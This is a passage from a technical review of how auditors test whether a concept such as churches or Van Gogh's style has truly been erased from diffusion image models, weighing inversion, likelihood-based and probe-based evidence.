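The team saw the collapse on an untrained network, designed a penalty against it, and then tested the penalty on an untrained network. The 5.8% bound accounts for chance in the choice of 50 pictures, but not for other ways a network could lack the concept and still reconstruct the picture.

Such networks exist, at least on paper. Replace the network that outputs zero with one that always outputs the same vector of ordinary Gaussian noise, $e$, whatever its input. Inversion then gives

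$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,e$$

at every step, which is the training formula itself. The squared length is as expected all the way, the seed's NLL is ordinary, and the sampler returns the exact latent. This network also knows nothing, yet it passes the length check with any picture. The noisy start of TINA+ would spoil its reconstructions somewhat, since it can't remove noise that differs from $e$. But removing noise is a general skill, and a model that had truly lost Van Gogh's style would still have it.

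Research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) gives a real example of the problem. A GAN's generator turns a short code into a picture in one pass, and it is trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) took a StyleGAN generator trained only on photographs of human faces and searched for codes that would reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings.

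Image2StyleGAN searched for codes that would make StyleGAN reproduce given images. The search failed with StyleGAN's usual code of 512 numbers, but worked when each of the generator's 18 layers had its own code, for 9,216 numbers in all. Faces came back best, but cats, dogs, paintings and cars were also reasonably good. The results were much worse when the generator had random weights.

The face generator would pass an untrained-network control, and it still reconstructs cars. Its weights matter for the reconstruction, but they supply a general ability to handle edges, colours and textures. An auditor who followed the reasoning in the inversion papers would conclude that a face generator has kept the concept of a car.

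Reconstruction quality also varied for reasons unrelated to the concept. StyleGANs trained on cars, cats or bedrooms gave poorer reconstructions than the one trained on faces. Abdal and colleagues attributed this to the lower quality of those training images.

Two of their other measurements did separate faces from the other subjects. The first was the distance between the recovered code and the code of the average face, which was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 75 for dogs, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. This is encouraging for checks like the one in TINA+, because here an unusual code did go with an unfamiliar subject in a capable model. But the test used only about five pictures per group, and the comparison was possible only because the researchers knew which subject the generator had learned.

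The second was blending. The generator made a convincing face from the point halfway between the codes of two faces, but it failed to make a convincing car or cat in the same way. Blends between different kinds of subject showed the contours of human faces. Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers build a face-like structure and the later layers paint a car over it. They conclude that any kind of image can be embedded, but "only the embedding of faces is semantically meaningful".

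Blending may not work as a test for diffusion models. In the experiments of Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani, a seed halfway between a church image's true seed and its recovered seed often gave a poor picture, even though the model had been trained on churches. The warning about reconstruction probably still applies. A Stable Diffusion seed has as many numbers as the latent it has to reproduce, so inversion has even more freedom to fit an image than Abdal and colleagues had with their codes.

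### Churches, parachutes and activity inside the network

TINA+'s results look stronger for objects than for Van Gogh. Averaged over eight erased models, it recovered churches 89.5% of the time and parachutes 88.5%. But Xiang and colleagues give no untrained-network results for these concepts. If the untrained network also scored 0 out of 50 for churches, the evidence ratio for one recovered church would be at least 15, though its score could easily be different with photographs of objects and a different classifier.

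The church results are also suspiciously similar across models. Seven of the eight scored between 90% and 94%, and STEREO scored 78%. The Scissorhands model scored 90%, although an earlier test found that this method's church edit had badly damaged the model's pictures in general. Perhaps all seven edits left churches equally intact, but a probe that mostly measures whether a network can still remove noise would give the same pattern.

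The team also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image generator built on a transformer instead of the older network design. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes in 50 pictures, while TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50. This suggests that the probe works on more than one network design. However, the clean control result for the length constraint comes from an untrained network of the older design, and the transformer has no matching control.

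Their remaining evidence is about the network's internal activity. They ran 50 recovered seeds each for churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench through the matching ESD models. On a two-dimensional map, the seeds of the four concepts were mixed together, but the activity they caused deep in the network fell into four clear groups. Xiang and colleagues regard this as consistent with leftover knowledge of the concepts.

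The separation between the parachute and church groups is consistent with the model having kept the concept, but it is probably about as likely if the concept was removed. A seed found by inversion leads back to its picture, and pictures of parachutes differ from pictures of churches in colour and layout. Any network that can process images would respond differently to the two, whether or not it had ever learned what a parachute is. Each group also came from a different ESD model, so the edits themselves could have caused some of the separation.

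### Seeds from the erased model and seeds from the unedited one

*M-ErasureBench* runs inversion tests on many more pictures. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 150 pictures for each of ten everyday classes, including ships and trucks. The tested models had concepts erased with ESD, UCE or Receler (which uses adversarial training). An object detector checks whether the class appears in the regenerated picture. Unlike TINA, these tests use standard DDIM inversion.

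| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts that name the class | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Seed found on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Seed found on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Seed found on the unedited model, prompt names the class | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
| Seed found on Stable Diffusion 1.5, empty prompt | 89.9% | 78.1% | 90.5% |

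The second row shows the usual inversion test, with rates above 90% for every method. The benchmark gives no rate for an untrained network, so we can't calculate an evidence ratio. If an untrained network recovered 48% here, as it did for Van Gogh with standard inversion, the ratio for one picture would be about 2. That is only a guess, since results for paintings may not carry over to ships.

The third row is more informative because nobody fitted those seeds to the erased model. An untrained network couldn't turn them into a picture, since to it they would be almost pure noise, so the denominator would probably be close to zero even without a length constraint. A success here suggests that the erased model still turns seeds into pictures much as the unedited one did. UCE gave 95.2%, almost the same as with seeds from the erased model, as you would expect if its edit, which only changes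 how the network reads the prompt, has little effect on an empty prompt.

ESD gave 57.3%, so the edit changed what many of the old seeds produce. But inversion on the ESD model found new seeds that worked 92.9% of the time, so an auditor who ran only the second test would miss the change.

Naming the class in the prompt lowered the rate for all three methods (fourth row). The edits steer the model away from the named concept even when the seed leads towards it.

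These tests can't easily show whether the concept comes from the weights or the seed. Another experiment replaced part of the latent with fresh noise partway through generation, in the region where the concept was forming. With an empty prompt and seeds found on the erased model, the rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE, and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Ships and trucks mostly vanished, while the rest of the picture stayed much the same. This is consistent with the ship coming from the seed, but it would also happen in a model that can still generate ships, because an empty prompt doesn't call for one in the replaced region.

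The last row is the hardest to explain. ESD reproduced the class far more often from the seeds of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a sister model, than from the seeds of its own unedited version. *M-ErasureBench* attributes this to a mismatch between the two models, which puts the seeds outside the regions where the edit suppresses the concept. If so, the mismatch should also have raised the rate for UCE, or at least left it unchanged, but the rate fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

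## Can a low likelihood show that the concept is gone?

A likely seed and a good reconstruction can't prove that a model kept a concept. The opposite inference is that a model has lost a concept if it assigns low density to images of it, or has a high denoising loss on them, which is used as a proxy for low density. For example, this inference works for churches only if models that can still draw churches rarely assign low densities to church photographs. Researchers who tried to use density to detect unfamiliar images found years ago that this condition fails.

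### Unfamiliar images with higher densities

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea of training a generative model on ordinary data and flagging any input with a low density. They used Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns noise into images through invertible steps, so its densities are exact. They trained one Glow on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and tested it on handwritten digits (MNIST). They trained another on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They reported results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

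| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images had far higher densities. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to 3,302 bits. Averaged on a log scale, the density at a house number was about $10^{994}$ times the density at a photograph of the kind the model had learned. But the model never generated anything that looked like a house number. An auditor who used the house numbers' densities as the standard for "familiar" would have wrongly concluded that this model had lost the concepts of dogs and trucks.

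The result for Glow also held for PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, and for the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images and reconstructs them. The effect went in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

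When Nalisnick and colleagues split the density into its seed term and its volume term, images of house numbers had slightly less likely seeds than CIFAR-10 photographs, but their volume term was high enough to give them a higher density overall. The volume term isn't the whole explanation, because house numbers still had the higher density in a version of Glow where that term is the same for every image. Simple pixel statistics explain the result better. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their variance in each colour channel is 11% to 21% lower, so they lie near the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is high. Pulling the pixels of any picture towards mid-grey also raised its density. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

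### The typicality test

One response was to stop asking for a high density and ask for an ordinary one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on the typical set, the region where almost all samples fall. It takes a batch of $M$ images and compares their average NLL with the model's usual average $H$:

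$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{NLL}(x_m) - H\,\right| .$$

The team estimated $H$ from the training images. They then drew many batches from held-out images of the familiar kind, computed $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and set the threshold so that 99% of the values fell below it. A batch above the threshold counts as unfamiliar. Because the formula uses an absolute value, the test catches densities that are too high as well as too low.

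Here is the share of unfamiliar batches that the test caught:

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | 2 per batch | 10 per batch | 25 per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, animals and vehicles | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothes | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothes | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| VAE, clothes | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothes | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
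| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False alarms stayed at or below 5%, so this was a real improvement. But the test needs batches of images, and in some cases it fails at any batch size. PixelCNN's densities for letters overlapped almost perfectly with its densities for clothes, although with the VAE the test could tell the same two sets apart from only two images. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. With a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR photographs were more typical than new faces, so no threshold could have rejected the photographs and accepted the faces.

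Another problem in auditing an erased model is that the test was designed to check whether a batch is a sample of the model's whole output, and a batch of only churches isn't one, even before the edit. Suppose church pictures have an average NLL one standard deviation above the model's overall average, with the same spread. The mean of 25 churches is then five standard errors above the overall average, and the test will flag nearly every such batch, even if the model often draws churches.

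### Does this carry over to diffusion models?

Those experiments are from 2018 and 2019 and used models that few people would now choose for image generation. Diffusion models make much better images, but their densities seem to have the same weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) says in its review of the field that exact likelihoods from diffusion models have the same limitations as other likelihood-based methods. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mainly criticize detectors built on classifiers, but they also conclude that diffusion models and normalizing flows have fundamental limitations for out-of-distribution detection.

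The most direct evidence comes from Karczewski and colleagues, who found blurry and cartoon-like images in the densest regions of diffusion models. On CIFAR-10, they took a partly noised picture, finished it 512 times with the ordinary sampler, and also finished it with a sampler that seeks high density. None of the 512 ordinary results had a higher density than the density-seeking one, whatever the amount of noise at the start. From a very noisy start, the density-seeking sampler produced a nearly blank image. In a model trained on photographs of churches, unnatural, simplified images had higher densities than the normal churches it generates, so even a model that generates only churches assigns realistic ones a comparatively low density.

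*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports a case where a low likelihood did accompany an unfamiliar object. It treated trucks as the unfamiliar class in CIFAR and paired each image with the label a classifier gave it. The diffusion model's estimated likelihood was much lower for a truck that the classifier had confidently mislabeled than for images it had labeled confidently and correctly. But the evidence is a handful of displayed examples, and the label was part of the diffusion model's input, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch between label and image. For a low likelihood to count as evidence that a concept is absent, trucks would also have to score high in a model trained on them, which these examples don't show.

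### Changing the coordinates changes the density

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a better model can't solve this, even if its density equals the true density everywhere. They start from the hard-to-reject principle that whether an object is unusual should not depend on how a computer stores the picture of it. If you can convert one format into another and back without losing anything, an ideal test should give the same answer in both.

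Densities break this principle. When an invertible map $f$ turns a picture $x$ into new coordinates $y = f(x)$, its density becomes

$$p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

where the determinant is the stretching factor at $x$, as before. Probabilities don't change, because the same pictures are in the set before and after the conversion.

Suppose a model outputs numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every number below 0.1 is a church. The density is 1, and 10% of outputs are churches. If we stretch the church interval a thousandfold and leave the rest alone, the density at every church drops to 0.001, but 10% of outputs are still churches.

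In many dimensions, a slight stretch of the coordinates can greatly lower the density. If new coordinates stretch the region around a church latent by 0.1% in each of its 16,384 dimensions, the log density there falls by 16.4, so the density falls by a factor of about 13 million.

Le Lan and Dinh take the argument to its limit in three steps. They begin by replacing the first coordinate with its rank, as a number between 0 and 1, then the second with its rank among points with the same first coordinate, and so on. This produces a uniform distribution on a cube, where every point has density 1, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell any two pictures apart.

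Next they show that the new density can follow any pattern you like. Pick a target $s(x)$ for every picture, continuous and bounded away from zero. Leave all coordinates except the last as they are, and replace the last with

$$y_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

This stretches space by $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $p_X(x)\cdot s(x)/p_X(x) = s(x)$. Changing a single coordinate can reverse the whole ranking.

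Ruling out such odd coordinates by requiring a fixed, well-known distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, would not prevent the trick. For any two points in a space of two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but makes the two points trade densities. They first transform a small region containing both points so that its density is uniform. Then they rotate the inside of a ball by half a turn around the points' midpoint, with the rotation fading to nothing at the ball's edge, and undo the first transformation. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays the same even though the two points have swapped places.

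The last step also matters for seed likelihood. If we rearrange an image generator's seeds with a map of this kind before feeding them in, the new generator makes every picture exactly as often as the old one. The image densities and the concept probability are therefore the same. But the seed behind a particular church picture can now have the NLL of a seed that the sampler would never draw, or it can have a typical NLL where the old seed did not. Diffusion models have less of this freedom because training ties the seeds to the noising process, but an edit changes the weights without enforcing that tie.

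Le Lan and Dinh also give an example without unusual coordinates. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all in shades of black. About 1 pixel in 1,000 is white and 1 in 10,000 is a certain dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities are consistent only with 1/1001.) Most people looking at the picture would pick the white pixels as the odd ones. But the black pixels spread over 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have equal densities, and only the dark grey has a low enough density to count as an anomaly.

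### Assumptions that would restore the inference

How well density detects unfamiliar data depends on what those data look like. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. But uniformity depends on the coordinates. Data that are uniform over pixels aren't uniform over latents, and photographs of churches aren't uniform over either.

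A better option is to replace the uniform assumption with an explicit background distribution and score each picture by the ratio of the two densities. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, since changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone has to guess the background, and a good guess for one kind of unfamiliar data may not suit another. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with detectors that use a classifier's internal features. When they selected the features that best separated ImageNet from one unfamiliar set, detection got worse on sets of textures and of plants and animals.

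In an audit of an erased model the background is easier to choose, because the unedited model is available. For one picture $x$, the auditor can compute

$$r(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the erased model's weights and $\theta^*$ for the unedited model's. As long as both models use the same encoder and decoder, the choice of coordinates cancels, and so does the amount of detail in the photograph. The argument of Le Lan and Dinh therefore counts against comparing church photographs with other photographs, as one would do with a reference set from COCO, but it doesn't count against comparing the same photograph before and after an edit.

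Results from Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) support comparing two models on the same images. House numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension under a model that had never been trained on them and 2.057 under a Glow that had. Digits scored 1.833 under a model trained on clothes and 1.262 under one trained on digits. In both cases, the model trained on that kind of image gave it the higher density (fewer bits), as it should. The wrong answers in that study came from comparing two sets of images under one model.

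The other workaround Le Lan and Dinh mention is to use probabilities of regions instead of densities at points. This requires someone to define the regions. For concept erasure, that means defining the set of all church pictures and measuring the probability that the model generates one.

### A thousandfold cut is a change of 6.9

The ratio $r(x)$ still has a problem of scale. If an edit makes churches a thousand times rarer and changes nothing else about them, the log density at every church picture falls by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

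Many harmless things change the log density by more than a thousandfold cut does. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the training photographs scored 3.386 bits per dimension and new photographs of the same kind scored 3.464. That difference is 166 nats per image, 24 times the effect of a thousandfold cut, yet nobody would say that the model lacked the concepts in the new photographs.

Chance variation is also larger. If an auditor compared the averages for two different sets of church pictures, and the pictures varied only as much as seeds do (a standard deviation of about 90), each set would need about 1,400 pictures to show a difference of 6.9 at two standard errors. The densities of generated images do vary roughly as seeds do. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) computed log likelihoods for samples from a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and found an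 earth mover's distance of about 9 between their distribution and a shifted version of the curve that seeds follow. That curve has a standard deviation of 39 for 3,072 dimensions.

Using the same pictures for both models removes most of this variation but leaves numerical error from the solver and from the random estimate of the volume term. That error has to be well below 6.9 for each model. Even then, the auditor has to explain why a change of 6.9 came from churches becoming rarer and not from a slight shift in contrast.

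Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2016), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, gave a general version of this argument. Take a good image model with density $p$ and build a bad one that uses $p$ for 1% of its samples and outputs noise with density $n$ for the other 99%. At every picture,

$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,n(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100 \approx \log p(x) - 4.6 .$$

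The bad model is useless, but its log density is never more than 4.6 below that of the good model. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels, while the differences between real models grow with the number of pixels and easily reach hundreds or thousands.

The same construction also describes an excellent edit. Suppose the prompt "a church" gives a parachute in 999 cases out of 1,000 and one of the old churches in the remaining case. The density at each church picture is then a thousandth of what it was, apart from a negligible contribution from the parachute pictures. An auditor who expected a much larger drop would conclude that the edit had done almost nothing.

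Theis and co-authors also observed that a model can have excellent samples and a terrible likelihood. For example, a generator could store 10,000 church latents and output one of them at random, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each number. Every picture it makes would be a church. But if the latent of a new church photograph differed from every stored one by about 1 per number, its NLL would be about 3.2 million, over a hundred times the NLL of an ordinary seed. The density at the new photograph would wrongly suggest that the generator lacks the concept of a church.

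### Low density on the tested pictures

Suppose the auditor computes $r(x)$ accurately for 50 church pictures and finds that the density has fallen by a factor of a million at each one. This would be a large drop, and it would still say little about the pictures that weren't in the test. The concept probability depends on the average ratio over all the churches the unedited model makes:

$$\frac{P_\theta(A)}{P_{\theta^*}(A)} = \mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid A)}\big[\,r(x)\,\big],$$

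where $A$ is the set of all church pictures and the average runs over the unedited model's own churches. A few pictures with a very large ratio can dominate this average.

Suppose 1% of the unedited model's churches stand in snow. The edit lowers the density at every other church a millionfold and raises the density at the snowy ones a hundredfold. The average ratio of new density to old is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1, so the model makes churches about as often as before, though almost all are now in snow. If the auditor draws 50 of the unedited model's churches at random, the chance that none of them has snow is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. Every tested picture would then show a millionfold drop, and the edit would seem to have worked.

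Including a snowy church in the sample doesn't help much if the auditor averages the log densities, as most reports do. With one snowy picture among the 50, the average log density still falls by 13.4, compared with 13.8 with none. Averaging the ratios of the edited model's density to the original's would give about 2, which would rightly alarm the auditor. But this estimate is very noisy, because nearly all of it comes from one picture. A reliable estimate needs enough pictures to cover every kind of church that the edited model might favour, and the auditor doesn't know which kinds those are.

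Test pictures from outside the unedited model miss a different part of $A$. A set of church photographs from the web may include few churches in the styles that the model often draws, and it will include none of the cartoon, toy or stained-glass churches that a classifier might also recognise. The ratio at these photographs can't bound the ratio on the rest of $A$.

A drop in likelihood that held everywhere in $A$ would limit the probability of the concept. But nobody seems to have a way to establish such a drop for a real image model without checking every image in $A$, which is infeasible because $A$ is a continuous set in 16,384 dimensions.

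### Methods that lower the likelihood on purpose

Some methods include the likelihood of the unwanted pictures in the training objective, so they are the best case for inferring from low likelihood that a concept is gone. The simplest is gradient ascent. Lu and colleagues measured low recognition rates for it by generating pictures and classifying them, but other probes of the same models gave more mixed results.

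Normalizing flows allow a cleaner experiment because their densities are exact. In *Taming Normalizing Flows* (2024), Malnick, Avidan and Fried fine-tune a flow that generates faces to make it less likely to produce a specific image or category of images. The fine-tuning takes minutes, and they report that it preserves the quality of other outputs.

A lower density at a chosen picture proves that a flow has become less likely to produce images sufficiently close to that picture, because the density is continuous. This is close to what the developer wants if the aim is to stop the model from copying one particular photograph. For a concept like churches, a flow has the same problem as a diffusion model. The developer can lower the density at a few hundred pictures, but the lost probability can move to other churches as easily as to parachutes, because the objective doesn't penalise churches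 outside the set.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) trains the model to produce a chosen substitute, such as random noise or pictures of something harmless, when the prompt names the concept. It doesn't lower the likelihood directly because a higher denoising loss doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood. Extra terms in the objective keep the weights that matter for other concepts close to their old values and rehearse those concepts during training.

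They prove that this lowers the expected log likelihood of the concept's pictures. The proof assumes that the original model had learned the data perfectly and that the new one learns the substitute perfectly. Write $p$ for the distribution of real church pictures and $q$ for the substitute. The average drop in log likelihood on real churches is then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) \ge 0 .$$

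The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any substitute that differs from $p$ satisfies it, even one made up entirely of churches. Suppose church latents followed a standard Gaussian around some average church in each of the 16,384 dimensions, and the substitute shifted that average by 0.05 in every dimension. The new model would still draw a church every time, but the drop would be ½ × 16,384 × 0.05², or about 20, which is three times the drop from making churches a thousand times rarer.

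When noise is the substitute, the likelihood drops enormously and the prompt does stop producing the concept. But the claim of removal then rests on the choice of substitute, not on the size of the drop. Heng and Soh tested the outputs directly by generating pictures with the edited models and running classifiers on them. Their theorem covers only the likelihood under the prompt that names the concept, not under an empty prompt or a description of a building with a steeple and a bell.

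Likelihood is a weaker test when the method trains the model to lower it. A high loss on the photographs used for the edit mostly confirms that the training ran as intended. A large drop in the ratio on church photographs not used in the edit would be better evidence, because the effect would have spread beyond the training pictures. But someone still has to choose those photographs, and they might not include snowy churches.

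## What do tests without likelihood find in the same models?

A tester can also, without using likelihood, give an erased model various kinds of help in producing the removed concept and count how often the concept appears. Lu and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven erasure methods to remove one concept at a time. The concepts were ten objects, including churches, parachutes and tench, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

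Six of the seven methods have already come up: UCE, RECE, the two forms of ESD, gradient ascent and STEREO. The seventh, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

### Two ways an edit could work

An erased model that draws a landscape when prompted for a church may have lost the concept, since even an unedited model draws something coherent when the prompt is a string of random letters. But the model may also still contain the concept, and the edit may only steer the prompt away from it.

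Lu and colleagues call the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. Bayes' rule for a prompted model helps to separate them:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c) = \nabla\log p(x) + \nabla\log p(c\mid x).$$

The left side is the direction in which a picture $x$ becomes more probable given the prompt $c$. On the right, the first term pulls towards pictures that the model makes without any prompt, and the second towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term, so "church" points away from churches, but $p(x)$ at church pictures stays the same. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ at church pictures. The prompt still points towards them, and the model produces something nearby that it can still draw.

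In the published version, Lu and colleagues describe destruction as a reduction in the "unconditional likelihood" of generating the concept, meaning its probability under an empty prompt. None of their probes measures this probability directly. Each probe gives the model a different kind of help, and they infer the mechanism from the outputs.

### What the probes recovered

Two of the probes search for an input. Textual inversion fits a new prompt encoding to pictures of the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk looks for adversarial prompts. In another probe, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps in generating a picture of the concept, and the erased model runs the rest. Under Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the latent is still about 96% noise after 10 steps, though the rough layout may already be there.

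The noise probe keeps the ordinary prompt and adds extra randomness at every step, so that sampling covers a wider range. Classifier guidance pushes the image towards the concept, using a small separate network trained to recognise that concept in noisy latents. Lu and colleagues added the classifier guidance probe in the published version of their paper. Its rates below come from a third-party summary of that version, and the other figures in the summary match the preprint's.

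| Recovery rate (%) | UCE | ESD-x | RECE | Task Vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8 | 21.0 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Picture begun by the unedited model, 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Picture begun by the unedited model, 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
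| Added noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 45.6 | 47.8 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Classifier guidance and added noise | 75.6 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| *Accuracy on unrelated concepts* | 75.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

The unedited model draws these concepts recognisably 78.0% of the time. With classifier guidance and added noise together, the UCE model comes within three percentage points of that. Under every probe, UCE and ESD-x appear to make the model avoid the concepts rather than destroy its knowledge of them. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying that knowledge.

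The methods in between are harder to rank because their order depends on the probe. RECE looks slightly better than Task Vector under UnlearnDiffAtk (7.2% against 10.3%) but far worse under textual inversion (58.2% against 6.2%). STEREO resists both searches, but it still finishes 21.2% of images as churches when the unedited model runs the first 10 steps, up from 3.2% when the unedited model runs only the first 5.

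Classifier guidance with added noise recovered more than textual inversion for every method except RECE. Textual inversion was weaker than UnlearnDiffAtk against gradient ascent. In some cases, such as a church example that Lu and colleagues show, the noise probe succeeded where both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

They also tried inpainting, where the model fills a hole in the middle of a picture of the concept. The classifier then recognised the concept in 69.1% of pictures for UCE and 61.7% for gradient ascent, against 77.7% for the unedited model. These rates are weaker evidence that the concept survived than they appear, because the hole covered 19% of the picture and the classifier judged the whole of it, so about four fifths of its input was the original church. A picture with the hole left blank might score nearly as high. Scores for the hole alone are more useful.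 Its CLIP similarity to the concept's name was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

In the last probe, Lu and colleagues edited models more and more strongly and measured how far the average picture moved from the unedited model's in CLIP's representation. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the models often ended up drawing one consistent substitute. Under ESD, most of the movement came early, and the substitutes were as varied as pictures made without a prompt.

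The similarity scores for ordinary prompts fit this account. Pictures from gradient ascent models are closer to the erased concept's name than pictures from UCE models (24.3 against 22.4), although the classifier finds the concept less often in the gradient ascent pictures. This would happen if gradient ascent turned churches into something church-like. But the scores vary a lot between concepts, and the team acknowledges that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

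### Ordinary samplers bring some of it back

The noise experiments also showed that concept probability depends on the sampler. Lu and colleagues describe the erased models as drawing the concept close to 0% of the time with the deterministic sampler. With DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise as it runs, the rate was 16.9% for UCE, 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. Switching samplers requires no search and no pictures of churches, only a different setting in ordinary software. If you certified the UCE model at 4.4% and your users preferred DDPM, the actual rate would be nearly four times the certified one.

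Adding more noise than DDPM does raised the UCE rate only to 21.9%, and the team got that figure by keeping the best of 24 attempts at each prompt. Most of the effect on UCE therefore seems to come from using a random sampler at all. But for ESD-u, the extra noise doubled the rate to 27.7%.

Lu and colleagues support the noise probe with a proof sketch. They assume that the erased model's predictions keep a weak trace of the concept, and conclude that a sampler with added noise produces the concept with a probability above zero. This conclusion holds for any network whose sampler adds Gaussian noise, even one never trained on images of churches, so it adds little to the evidence from the measured rates.

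### The cost of resisting the probes

For each erased concept, Lu and colleagues checked whether the model could still draw the other twelve. Ranking the methods in the table by the highest rate that any probe reached gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on unrelated concepts. Only ESD-x and RECE trade places, and their unrelated accuracy differs by 0.4 points. Gradient ascent never exceeds 6.5% on the probes in the table, but its accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.2%. The unedited model's 78.0% is a rough baseline, so gradient ascent lost about a third of the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

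When Lu and colleagues erased Van Gogh, gradient ascent and STEREO did the most damage to the model's ability to generate churches and Picasso's style. They suspect that aggressive edits distort the whole region around a concept. They also leave open whether an ideal edit that removes Van Gogh should remove Edvard Munch too.

The trade-off makes a low recovery rate harder to interpret, since a damaged model may fail a probe for reasons unrelated to the concept. General damage can't explain all of the low rate, though. If the gradient ascent model had kept churches and simply drew everything a third less reliably, textual inversion should have recovered roughly 48% of pictures, two-thirds of the 71.2% for UCE, but it recovered 0.6%. Still, some probes may depend on abilities that break sooner than plain drawing does, and nobody checked whether textual inversion could still teach these models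 an unrelated new object.

The results also depend on the settings, and each column of the table shows one method at one strength. The team ran gradient ascent cautiously and stopped training early for two of the concepts, because longer runs damage the model. Gentler gradient ascent would probably give results closer to UCE's in both respects.

### Bringing the concept back by further training

Lu and colleagues left the erased weights alone. *Erased or Dormant?* reports what happens when someone trains them further. The study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and five painters' styles erased by ESD or UCE, and compared two kinds of retraining. DreamBooth is a standard way to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other kind runs ESD's objective in reverse and pulls the prompt back towards the concept. A classifier then counted how often the object appeared:

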